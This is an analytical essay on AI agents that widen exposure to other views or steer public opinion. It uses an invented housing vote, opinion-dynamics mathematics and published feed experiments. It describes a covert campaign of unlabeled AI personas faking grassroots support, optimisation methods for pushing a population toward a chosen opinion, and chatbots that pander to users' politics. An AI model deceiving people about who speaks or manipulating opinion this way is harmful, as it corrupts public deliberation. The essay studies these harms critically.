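# The ethics of AI agents that shape public opinion: widening exposure to other views and steering a population

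## What are the two kinds of influence, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose much of what people read about politics, and they now write a growing part of it. Their operators can use them to influence public opinion in two ways. Widening exposure aims to let people meet views and reasons they would otherwise miss, whatever they then conclude. Steering aims to get people to hold a particular opinion that the operator chose in advance. Both can run on the same software and use the same arguments and data about readers. So although widening exposure sounds like the work of a good library and steering sounds like propaganda, it takes some care to say how they differ morally and whether that difference holds up in the cases that fall between.

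Three invented cases illustrate the question. A city is about to vote on allowing apartment buildings on streets that now have only single-family houses. Supporters expect lower rents, while opponents expect crowded schools and the loss of streets they like. Residents argue about the plan on a local social network.

The company that owns the network runs the two-sided agent, an AI account visibly labeled as AI and with the company's name. The software estimates each resident's side from their posts, then shows supporters the best argument against the plan and opponents the best argument for it in their feeds. No resident asked for this, though any resident can mute the account. The company has given the software one target, the share of residents who can state the other side's argument in terms that side would accept. It does not measure how anyone plans to vote.

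A group that wants the plan to pass runs the campaign agent, which consists of several hundred AI accounts on the same network. Each account has a name, a photograph and a resident's manner of speaking, and none is labeled as AI. They send only arguments for the plan, to supporters and opponents alike. The group polls the city every week, and the software keeps the messages that coincided with a rise in support, rewrites the others and tries again. To make the case harder, we can suppose that every argument it sends is true and that it deceives people only about who is talking.

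The one-sided agent falls between these. It has the same company, label, mute button, stock of arguments and target as the two-sided agent, but it sends posts only to opponents of the plan. The company might have an innocent reason for this. Perhaps opponents in this city have hardly ever talked to a renter, while supporters hear objections daily. Or the company might want the plan to pass and see this as a respectable way to help. In either case, opponents would see the same posts, and anyone persuaded by them would move toward supporting the plan.

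### What counts as an AI agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents as systems that can pursue complex goals across several domains with little outside control. They also review older definitions, including a much broader one from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which counts as an agent anything we can regard as sensing its surroundings and doing something that affects them. The broader definition suits the ethics of public opinion better, because some of the software that most affects what people read does only one job.

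Feed-ranking systems predict which posts a person will respond to and put those posts first. They don't write anything, but they influence people by choosing which posts to show first and which to leave out.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) notes that chatbots, unlike a newspaper or broadcaster, do not give their whole audience the same text, and that their answers can depend on what the user has already revealed. The British government's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the United Kingdom's 2024 election.

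Automated accounts post in public alongside people, and those without a label are disguised as people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information ecosystems, separates accounts that only repost central messages on a fixed schedule from synthetic personas that keep up distinct identities under human direction. The most sophisticated are swarms whose agents adapt their tactics and even revise their intermediate goals. The campaign agent is somewhere in the middle, since it adapts its messages to the polls while people fix its goal. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that coordinated accounts of this sort can infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list confirmed cases of simpler uses of AI in real influence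 operations, which are coordinated campaigns to affect public opinion that conceal who is behind them.

Mediators, finally, work inside a discussion that people have agreed to hold. The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) cites the online platform pol.is and the United Nations' digital dialogues for peace as examples, both of which use AI as a moderator. A mediator can have an effect without arguing for anything, for example by misrepresenting one group's view in a summary or leaving a point off the list for follow-up.

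The three invented agents are all automated accounts, but the moral question is the same for other kinds of AI system. A feed-ranking system could rank posts in favour of the plan higher only for residents who oppose it, and a chatbot could bring up the other side's arguments whenever a resident asked about the vote.

### Persuasion, manipulation and nudges

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2022) defines automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and deliver targeted interventions that shape their behaviour. The definition has to be slightly wider to cover all three agents, because the campaign agent sends everyone the same side of the case and could do so without a profile of any reader. Here the term means the use of AI, often with data about people, to deliver interventions that shape what they think or do.

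Bioethicists, who have to decide when a patient's consent is valid, have long sorted influence into three categories. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) summarises them as rational persuasion, which works by reason and argument; coercion, which works by irresistible threats; and manipulation, which is everything in between. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject.

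"Everything in between" includes charm, nagging and guilt trips as well as outright trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if manipulation is defined this broadly and is always wrong, then no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few people would accept. It is safer to say that manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think is wrong. This leaves the exact definition open for now, since theorists disagree about whether manipulation consists of bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, classes manipulation as a form of power, alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force.

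A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a decision to get people to choose better, while leaving every option open. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that even nudges that only supply information might manipulate people through the selection of which information to present. That worry applies to the one-sided agent, which supplies sound arguments and selects who gets them.

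### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Widening people's exposure to other views assumes that they are missing some. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can be cut off from other views in two ways, and that people usually confuse the two when they talk about "echo chambers".

An epistemic bubble is a social structure in which relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. That person would hear about every development in opera and ballet but might entirely miss what was going on in rap, or the country's slide into fascism. The circle also breeds overconfidence, because each new friend who agrees seems to add support, even though the friends came together because they were similar. Nguyen, following Wittgenstein, compares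 this to checking a newspaper by reading a second copy of it. The campaign agent deliberately exploits the same mistake by running several hundred accounts that look like separate neighbours but repeat a single source.

An echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, is a social structure in which insiders actively discredit outside voices. Members may hear those voices, but they have learned not to trust them. Nguyen's toy example is a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the mind of everyone outside the group, so outsiders will deny that the ghosts exist. When a follower meets an outsider who does deny it, the leader has already predicted the denial, so it carries no weight as evidence against the doctrine and adds to the leader's record of successful predictions.

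A remedy for one condition can therefore fail for the other. Someone in a bubble has no prior reason to dismiss a new voice, so hearing the missing argument may be enough. In an echo chamber, the same argument may have no effect or may strengthen the distrust. Some opponents of the housing plan may never have heard a good case for it, and the two-sided agent is a sensible idea for them. Others may belong to a residents' group whose organisers have told them that property developers are behind every argument for the plan. They would take such an argument from a company's AI account as proof that the organisers were right. The campaign agent would be even worse if anyone exposed it, because the organisers' story about fake support would then be true.

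Nearly everyone relies on others for knowledge of medicine or the climate, and echo chambers work by corrupting that reliance, so Nguyen does not regard the people in them as stupid. Distrust of most other people is also sometimes justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, for example, had good reason to think most of the surrounding voices corrupt. An operator who wants to widen exposure therefore has to find out both what people have not heard and why they are not listening. A social network's data on who reads what will mostly show what they have not heard.

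### From the "Daily Me" to the chatbot

The fear that technology would confine people to their own opinions is older than social media. The University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* recounts that in 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted the "Daily Me", a newspaper whose every component the reader would choose beforehand. Some enthusiasts thought this a utopia, but Sunstein, a legal scholar, made it the central worry of the 2001 book *Republic.com*. When Sunstein and Fallows exchanged letters about the book in the *New York Review of Books*, Sunstein called the Daily Me a thought experiment, meant to draw attention to two things that a system of free expression needs and people tend to neglect: encounters that nobody planned or chose, and shared experiences. Sunstein did not suggest that most internet users were narrowing their horizons.

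In Sunstein's account, readers narrow their own exposure to other views. Eli Pariser, the activist who popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011, instead blamed the software that search engines and social networks use to personalise what people see. He wrote of the new gatekeepers, "This time, they're not people, they're code" (quoted in Bestavros, 2011, *When the Internet thinks for you!*). The difference matters morally because a reader who picks a partisan newspaper knows about the choice, whereas many people who use a search engine don't know that their results are filtered.

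Conversational AI combines the two mechanisms. People pick the system that suits them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning of two chatbots and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People also ask leading questions. In the two experiments of *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), users of chat-based search sought out agreeable information more than users of ordinary web search did, and a chatbot that shared their opinion could make this worse. The system also adapts to the person. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-driven personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without naming their politics. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different personas. *Artificial intelligence acts as an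 ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a study in which a Brazilian team told 21 language models the user's politics. All 21 shifted their answers towards the user, some much more than others.

Not every system does this on every topic. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, randomly assigning political identities to otherwise identical users. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user, Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position regardless of the user's politics. The practical harm may also be small so far. The AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

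Most of what several of these researchers call an echo chamber is a bubble in Nguyen's terms, because it omits opposing views rather than discrediting them. The Brazilian team found answers that were factually correct but left out whatever clashed with the user's outlook, and a chatbot can mirror its user without discrediting anybody. If the isolation does come from omission, a well-made two-sided agent has some chance of relieving it.

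### Where the two kinds of influence might come apart

The definitions separate widening exposure from steering by their aim. This is a natural place to start, but an operator with open-minded aims may still shift a population's opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions even though nobody had designed them to persuade. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge such influence when no identifiable human intention accounts for it.

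One might instead judge influence by its method, asking whether it gives people reasons they can inspect. The campaign agent does better on this test than one would expect, because its arguments are true. Any objection has to be to how the group selects those arguments or to the invented neighbours who deliver them. A standard of openness rules out the invented neighbours, but it is less clear what that standard requires of the one-sided agent, whose label tells opponents who is talking to them but not that supporters are getting nothing. The three agents differ less on consent than their reputations suggest, because none of the operators asked the residents first, although the company does let them mute its account.

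The two-sided agent differs from the one-sided agent only in treating both sides the same way. Anyone who approves of the first and objects to the second must think that even-handedness matters in itself, or that its absence is a sign of something else.

The remaining issue is power, meaning who can influence whom and who can stop them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that persuasive AI will consolidate influence among already powerful actors, and Timoneda observes that whoever controls how a chatbot treats its users controls a form of political speech that can change without notice. The company behind the two-sided agent also has this kind of power, because it could turn its account into the one-sided agent by changing one setting, and opponents of the plan would see no difference in their feeds.

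## Can the system's objective show which kind it is?

Widening exposure and steering differ in their aims, and people's aims are hard to inspect. Software's aim is easier to inspect because someone had to write it down as an objective, a number the software is designed to raise or lower. An auditor might hope to tell from the objective whether the system widens exposure or steers.

The objective identifies the campaign agent, because it is support for the plan in the weekly poll. It does not distinguish the other two agents, which both have as their objective the percentage of residents who can state the other side's argument. An auditor might therefore prefer to score the effect on the public as a whole, and the usual measure is polarisation. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), a survey, reports Stray's proposal to build polarisation measures into recommender systems and monitor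 them continuously. A small mathematical model can show how the three agents would score on polarisation.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990, and most work on this question still uses it. Each person *i* has two opinions, both numbers between −1 (completely against) and +1 (completely in favour). The inner opinion, *s*ᵢ, never changes. The expressed opinion, *z*ᵢ, is a compromise between the inner opinion and what the people around *i* are expressing. Everyone keeps recalculating it as an average:

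*z*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, which is zero if *i* never hears *j*. In *Opinion maximization in social networks*, Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) explain the formula as the choice of someone who dislikes both departing from their own belief and disagreeing with their neighbours. If everybody keeps averaging, the expressed opinions settle at a single equilibrium.

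Multiplying out the formula gives *z*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ) = *s*ᵢ for each person *i*. In matrix form, these equations are (*I* + *L*)*z* = *s*, so the equilibrium is *z* = (*I* + *L*)⁻¹*s*. *I* is the identity matrix, and *L* is the graph Laplacian, a matrix whose diagonal holds the total weight each person gives to others and whose other entries are −*w*ᵢⱼ.

*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) defines polarisation as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the mean expressed opinion. This sum is zero when everyone expresses the same opinion, whatever that opinion is.

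### Four residents

Suppose the city has four residents. Persons 1 and 2 oppose the housing plan and persons 3 and 4 support it, so *s* = (−1, −1, 1, 1). Each talks only to the other person on the same side, and every link has a weight of 1. Since they hear only agreement, they express exactly what they believe. The mean opinion is 0 and polarisation is 4.

The two-sided agent links persons 2 and 3 so that each hears the other. Person 1 settles at *z*₁ = (−1 + *z*₂)/2 and person 2 at *z*₂ = (−1 + *z*₁ + *z*₃)/3. The two sides are symmetric, so *z*₃ = −*z*₂, which gives *z*₂ = −3/7 and *z*₁ = −5/7. The one-sided agent lets person 2 hear person 3 but not the reverse. The campaign agent adds an outside source that everyone hears and that stays at +1 regardless of any replies.

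| Agent | Expressed opinions | Mean | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Two-sided | (−0.71, −0.43, 0.43, 0.71) | 0 | 1.39 |
| One-sided | (−0.6, −0.2, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 2.04 |
| Campaign | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The campaign agent gets the best polarisation score and also shifts the average opinion furthest. It leaves supporters where they were and moves opponents halfway towards them, which narrows the gap between the two groups.

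This is partly because the campaign agent reaches all four residents and the two-sided agent reaches only two. If the two-sided agent also linked persons 1 and 4, polarisation would fall to 0.44 and the mean would stay at 0, so the ranking could go either way. But a score on which a covert campaign can do well can't certify that a system is harmless, and this score is the same whichever side the campaign takes. If the outside source sits at any value *c* between −1 and +1, the opponents end up at (*c* − 1)/2 and the supporters at (*c* + 1)/2. The two groups are always 1 apart, so polarisation is 1.0 whether the campaign promotes support, opposition or neutrality, while the mean is *c*/2.

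Musco and colleagues minimise polarisation plus disagreement, where disagreement is the sum of squared gaps in opinion between linked people. Including disagreement makes the two-sided agent look worse, because it links two people who disagree, and its combined score is 2.29. The campaign agent scores 1.0 if we count only links between residents, each of whom now agrees with their one neighbour. Counting links to the campaign's own source raises its score to 3.0, but an auditor could do that only after finding the source.

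### Why mutual links leave the average alone

The mean in the table stays at 0 for the two-sided agent and moves for the others. Adding up the four equations shows why. A mutual link between persons 2 and 3 puts *z*₂ − *z*₃ into person 2's equation and *z*₃ − *z*₂ into person 3's. These terms cancel, so the expressed opinions have the same total as the inner ones. With the one-sided agent, only person 2's equation has the extra term. It equals −1.2, so the expressed opinions must add up to 1.2, which gives a mean of 0.3.

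Gionis and colleagues call this property surprising. They conclude that a campaign cannot create goodwill by rearranging links in a network where influence is mutual. They also note that the result fails once anyone's expressed opinion is fixed, as the opinion of the campaign's source is.

An auditor who watched the mean instead could mistake exposure for steering. The two people's changes in opinion cancel only if they give each other equal weight, and Gionis and colleagues think unequal influence is the more natural assumption. Suppose person 2 gives person 3's argument a weight of 1, but person 3 gives person 2's argument only half that. The mean then rises to 0.125, even though the agent treated both sides identically. The supporters may simply have had the better argument, in which case a rule against moving the mean would forbid people to learn from what they had been shown.

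The result of a vote can also change while the mean opinion stays the same. If three residents never talk, and one is firmly against the plan (−1) while the other two are mildly for it (0.2 each), the plan wins by two votes to one. If mutual links of weight 1 join all three, their opinions settle at −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1. The mean is still −0.2, but the plan now loses by three votes to none if people vote as they speak.

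### What researchers ask their systems to do

Much of the published work states openly which way the system should push opinion. In the problem that Gionis and colleagues call CAMPAIGN, the operator picks a fixed number of people, holds their expressed opinions at the favourable extreme, and tries to make the total opinion in the network as favourable as possible. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but adding one person at a time, always the one who helps most, guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result. On a network of 34 karate club members, this method tended to pick well-connected people with unfavourable inner opinions. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and Pitoura, 2026) drops the assumption that the operator knows everyone's inner opinion. Its method is designed for the worst case and handles networks of a million people in minutes.

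The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) lists other ways to raise the total, such as changing how susceptible people are to persuasion. One method it describes is to recommend new links between a leader and chosen followers. This method resembles the one-sided agent, except that its designers state its purpose.

*Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning* (Borkar and Reiffers-Masson, 2019) describes the method closest to the campaign agent's. A planner, either a government or the owner of a social network, wants to move opinion "in a given direction" and has a limited budget to spend on influencing particular people. Each time one of those people updates their opinion, they either adopt the planner's, with some probability, or copy a neighbour's. The planner does not know who listens to whom, so it uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and feedback.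 The software observes people's interactions, estimates how much a little more spending on each person would raise total support in the long run, and gradually shifts the budget to the people for whom that increase is largest. The paper's examples, taking the bus to work and saving energy at home, are benign, but the mathematics would be the same for a housing vote or any other opinion the planner preferred.

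Researchers have also tried to bring opinions together. *Measuring and moderating opinion polarization in social networks* (Matakos, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2017) uses the same model as Gionis and colleagues and shares two authors with that work. It measures polarization by the squared distance of opinions from 0, which it treats as neutral, rather than from the mean. In one task, a limited number of people are chosen and their inner opinions are reset to 0 to reduce this measure as much as possible. The other task does the same with expressed opinions.

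*PACIFIER* (Liao, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) trains a neural network to do both tasks, choosing users one after another so that polarisation falls early and stays low. The training used only artificial networks of at most 50 people, each with two opposed camps, but the tests used 15 real Twitter networks with up to 155,599 users. For expressed opinions, PACIFIER beat the strongest competing method by 21.1% on average. It can also remove users from the network. In the example of the four residents, removing both opponents would reduce polarisation around the mean to zero. PACIFIER's own measure would show no improvement, because the two remaining supporters would be as far from neutral as before.

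Measuring from neutral penalizes the campaign agent to some extent. The agent scores 2.0 on total squared distance from 0, which is worse than the two-sided agent's 1.39 but better than the one-sided agent's 2.4. But its ranking below the two-sided agent depends on the squaring. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) measures extremity by the average distance from neutral, without squaring. On that measure, the campaign agent again scores better than the two-sided agent, with 0.5 against 0.57.

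### Is the middle a neutral place to send people?

If PACIFIER held the expressed opinions of persons 2 and 3 at 0, the four residents' opinions would settle at (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The mean would be 0 and polarisation would be 0.5, lower than for any agent in the table. But the two sides would still not be linked, and nobody would have heard an opposing argument.

This is steering by the definition used here, because the operator has chosen an opinion in advance, even though that opinion lies in the middle. *Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) also sets chosen people's inner opinions to 0, but on its scale 0 is an extreme, and the goal is to push the average as low as possible. The instruction to the software is almost the same in both cases, and whether it produces moderates or partisans depends on where someone placed 0 on the scale. In the housing dispute,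 people could disagree about where it belongs. A resident who wants duplexes but no apartment buildings is a moderate if the scale runs from no new housing to towers everywhere, but an opponent if it measures support for the plan.

Matakos and colleagues would probably object that they intend something gentler. They describe resetting an inner opinion as education, in which people see the other side's viewpoint and adopt a moderate one. The exposure they describe is widening, but they assume the moderate result, and their objective measures only that result. A resident who studied the best case for the plan and still firmly opposed it would count as a failure under this objective but a success under the two-sided agent's. One can still think that a less divided public is worth having and that pushing people to the middle is less objectionable than pushing them to one side, but anyone who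 makes this defence should acknowledge that it defends a kind of steering.

Language models may also have their own version of a neutral position. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve posts on contested topics while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then added such an editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where it pulls each message some way towards the opinion it treats as neutral. They compare it to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone hears and who never changes position. The editor therefore acts like the campaign agent's fixed source, although its only stated objective was to improve people's writing. The researchers also tested the feature on the social network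 X in which the chatbot Grok explains a post. Grok's added context supported the post's stance more often when the post opposed abortion rights than when it supported them, and the researchers traced this to one guideline in X's instructions.

An objective is therefore better evidence that a system steers than that it doesn't. If the objective rewards moving people towards a chosen opinion, the system is steering, even if that opinion is in the middle. If the objective specifies no opinion, the system may still steer through side effects or by choosing whom it reaches, as the one-sided agent does. An advantage of the two-sided agent's target is that a resident can meet it while holding any view, but an auditor would also have to check who receives the posts.

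### How far to trust the model

The Friedkin-Johnsen model is convenient, and it also has experimental support. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's judgement that it is the only framework of its kind whose predictions researchers have checked in a sustained series of experiments on people. But the model is simple, and it leaves out two things that matter here.

One effect the model leaves out is backlash. Each expressed opinion is an average with positive weights, so hearing a supporter can only pull an opponent towards support. Real people can react against a message, especially in an echo chamber. *Rebalancing Social Feed* (2023) cites an experiment on people to warn that minimising polarisation directly may backfire in this way, and adds that it may infringe users' freedom of expression. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) belongs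 to a line of work that replaces simple averaging with a process in which people favour evidence for what they already think.

The model also leaves out reasons. Inner opinions never change, so nobody in the model is ever convinced of anything. Person 2 expresses a milder opinion because of the link, but would return to −1 without it. The equation represents a sound argument, a guilt trip and an invented neighbour with the same kind of weight. We can therefore use the model to show that a score misses something, but not to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

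In some simulations, language models play the residents and exchange opinions in words. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini genders, ages and personality traits and had them exchange opinions with like-minded neighbours for 30 simulated days. Clusters of agreement formed in the two kinds of network that resemble real social networks. The study then tested two remedies. An "active nudge" showed anyone who took a polarised position an opposing view from another user, much as the two-sided agent would. A "passive nudge" sent people with extreme views remarks such as "Issues are rarely black and white". Both reduced the echo chambers. Wang and colleagues say that the passive nudge leaves people free to think for themselves. That is true, but it goes only to people with extreme views, and its message is that extreme views are usually too simple.

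Other simulations are less encouraging. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents drifted towards persistently biased sources. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that a few well-placed manipulators could raise polarisation considerably, and that none of the countermeasures tested fully reversed the increase.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to people. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or defect. Changing the same character description from a paragraph to a bulleted list cut GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, while a comparable change of format barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers argue that claims about policies and interventions need the strictest checks,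 and the claim that an agent would calm a city's housing dispute is one such claim.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a more basic mismatch. They fitted Friedkin-Johnsen and related models to discussions among language models about climate change, vaccines and gun control. The weight on an agent's initial opinion, which represents stubbornness in people, never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, improved the predictions most. A simulated opponent of the housing plan might therefore come to support it even with no agent in the network, because the underlying model tends to favour new housing.

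## Does showing people opposing views change them for the better?

The case for widening exposure usually rests on the factual premise that people who encounter the other side's views change for the better. Researchers have tested this on real social networks by altering what thousands of people see. "Better" can mean several things, since an experiment may change what people see, what they know, what they think about policy or how they feel about their opponents. People who argue about polarisation often conflate these effects, though an intervention can change one without changing the others.

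An early experiment had discouraging results on policy views. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and nonprofit groups on the other side, though the researchers did not tell participants this beforehand. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts.

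Ten survey questions on policy placed each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. After the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who had not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. For the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly, the estimate rises to 0.60 points. But the method attributes the whole difference between the groups to the people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance raises the estimate mostly by dividing the same difference among fewer people.

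Bail and colleagues could not tell why Republicans reacted as they did. The Republicans may have resented the prominent partisans whose posts the account retweeted, or they may have responded to seeing more politics of any kind. The account also retweeted a random sample of posts by the other side's politicians and pundits, which is very different from showing the other side's best argument, as the two-sided agent does.

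### News from the other side

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested exposure to news outlets. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third got an offer to subscribe to four liberal outlets such as MSNBC, another third got the same offer for four conservative outlets such as Fox News, and the rest got no offer. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, yet about half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a follow-up survey.

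Participants' answers to twenty questions on current political issues gave no evidence that the outlets had changed their opinions, but their feelings toward the parties did change a little. The survey asked them to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings is a common measure of affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side rather than disagreement about policy. Levy found that the gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered outlets on their own side. The estimate for those who subscribed is 0.96 degrees. Neither figure is a comparison with the control group, which dropped out of the follow-up survey at a different rate. Part of the effect may therefore come from news from people's own side making them more hostile.

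Levy uses a model to explain why feelings changed but opinions did not. An opinion in the model is a weighted average of several beliefs, and each party weights those beliefs by its own priorities. A person's feelings about a party then depend on the gap between the party's actual position and the position the person would reach by applying the party's priorities to their own beliefs.

Suppose two beliefs matter in the housing dispute, one about rents and one about schools, and each runs from −1 (bad for the plan) to +1 (good for it). An opponent gives schools a weight of 0.9 and rents 0.1, while supporters do the reverse. The opponent thinks the plan will crowd the schools (−1) and do nothing for rents (0), so their opinion is −0.9. Supporters agree about the schools but expect much lower rents (+1), so their opinion is 0.8. If supporters shared the opponent's beliefs but kept their own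 weights, their opinion would be −0.1. The opponent can't explain the gap of 0.9 between that and the supporters' actual opinion, and may attribute it to greed or stupidity.

Now suppose the opponent reads a good article and raises their belief about rents to 0.5. Their opinion barely moves, from −0.9 to −0.85, but the supporters' priorities now give 0.35, and the gap has halved to 0.45. The opponent still opposes the plan but better understands why others might support it. The model remains a conjecture, because Levy shows only that it fits the results, but it describes what the two-sided agent is supposed to do.

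The results of these two experiments are partly compatible, since one measured policy views and the other found its improvement in feelings. They do conflict on whether opposing content pushes conservatives further right. Levy found no substantial difference between groups in the effect on opinions, with a sample more than ten times as large. The type of content may explain the conflict, since a newspaper's reporting probably gives readers less to resent than a politician's attack.

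*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) suggests another reason why results could go either way. Its model includes repulsion, which the Friedkin-Johnsen model leaves out, so some encounters push people apart. More exposure to the other side can lower polarisation where such encounters are rare and raise it where they dominate. The model treats both sides alike, so it can't explain why only Republicans moved. But if it is roughly right, the housing company could not infer its agent's effect from an experiment in another city.

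### What people see and what they learn

An operator can change what people see. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment they ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 US election. For three months, Facebook showed a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users posts from friends, pages and groups of their own political leaning lower in their feeds. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from the other side rose much less, from 20.7% to 27.9%, because most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning.

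Users also compensated somewhat. They were more likely than the control group to react to a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to react to one from the other side.

Some changes to feeds have unwanted effects. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment during the same election that showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both.

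It is harder to show that people learn anything. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, followed 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds according to one of five algorithms, or left them alone:

- Two moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down.
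- One replaced political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value. This is a form of bridging, which means ranking content higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it.
- One added posts from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

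None of the five experiments improved people's knowledge of the news, including the one that added news. That is a poor sign for the hope that exposure informs people, but knowing the news is different from knowing why the other side thinks as it does. A resident might learn nothing new about the city council and still come to see what renters are worried about. None of the experiments measured, as a main outcome, whether people could state an opponent's argument in terms the opponent would accept, so the two-sided agent's target is close to untested.

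### What people think about policy

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of their eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). One likely reason is that the intervention had little political content to change, since such content made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed and news made up 6.7%. The newest-first experiment also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

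A later experiment on X suggests that feeds can affect opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched from chronological to ranked moved to the right on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Users who switched from ranked to chronological did not move back to the left.

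Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the ranked feed. So an experiment that turns an algorithm off, as the Facebook one did, could miss an effect that the algorithm had already had. The finding depends on about 1,200 people who were already using the chronological feed, which is not X's default, so they may be unusual. It is still a reason to worry about the one-sided agent. If the company sent posts only to opponents for a couple of months, restoring the balance afterward might not undo the effect.

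*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports another experiment, in which young American adults moved to the left on policy after researchers gave them incentives to follow progressive video creators during the 2024 campaign. The news outlets in Levy's study also leaned one way but did not change opinions, so a slanted source does not always persuade. Followers may trust a video creator more than a news outlet they subscribed to after seeing it suggested in a survey.

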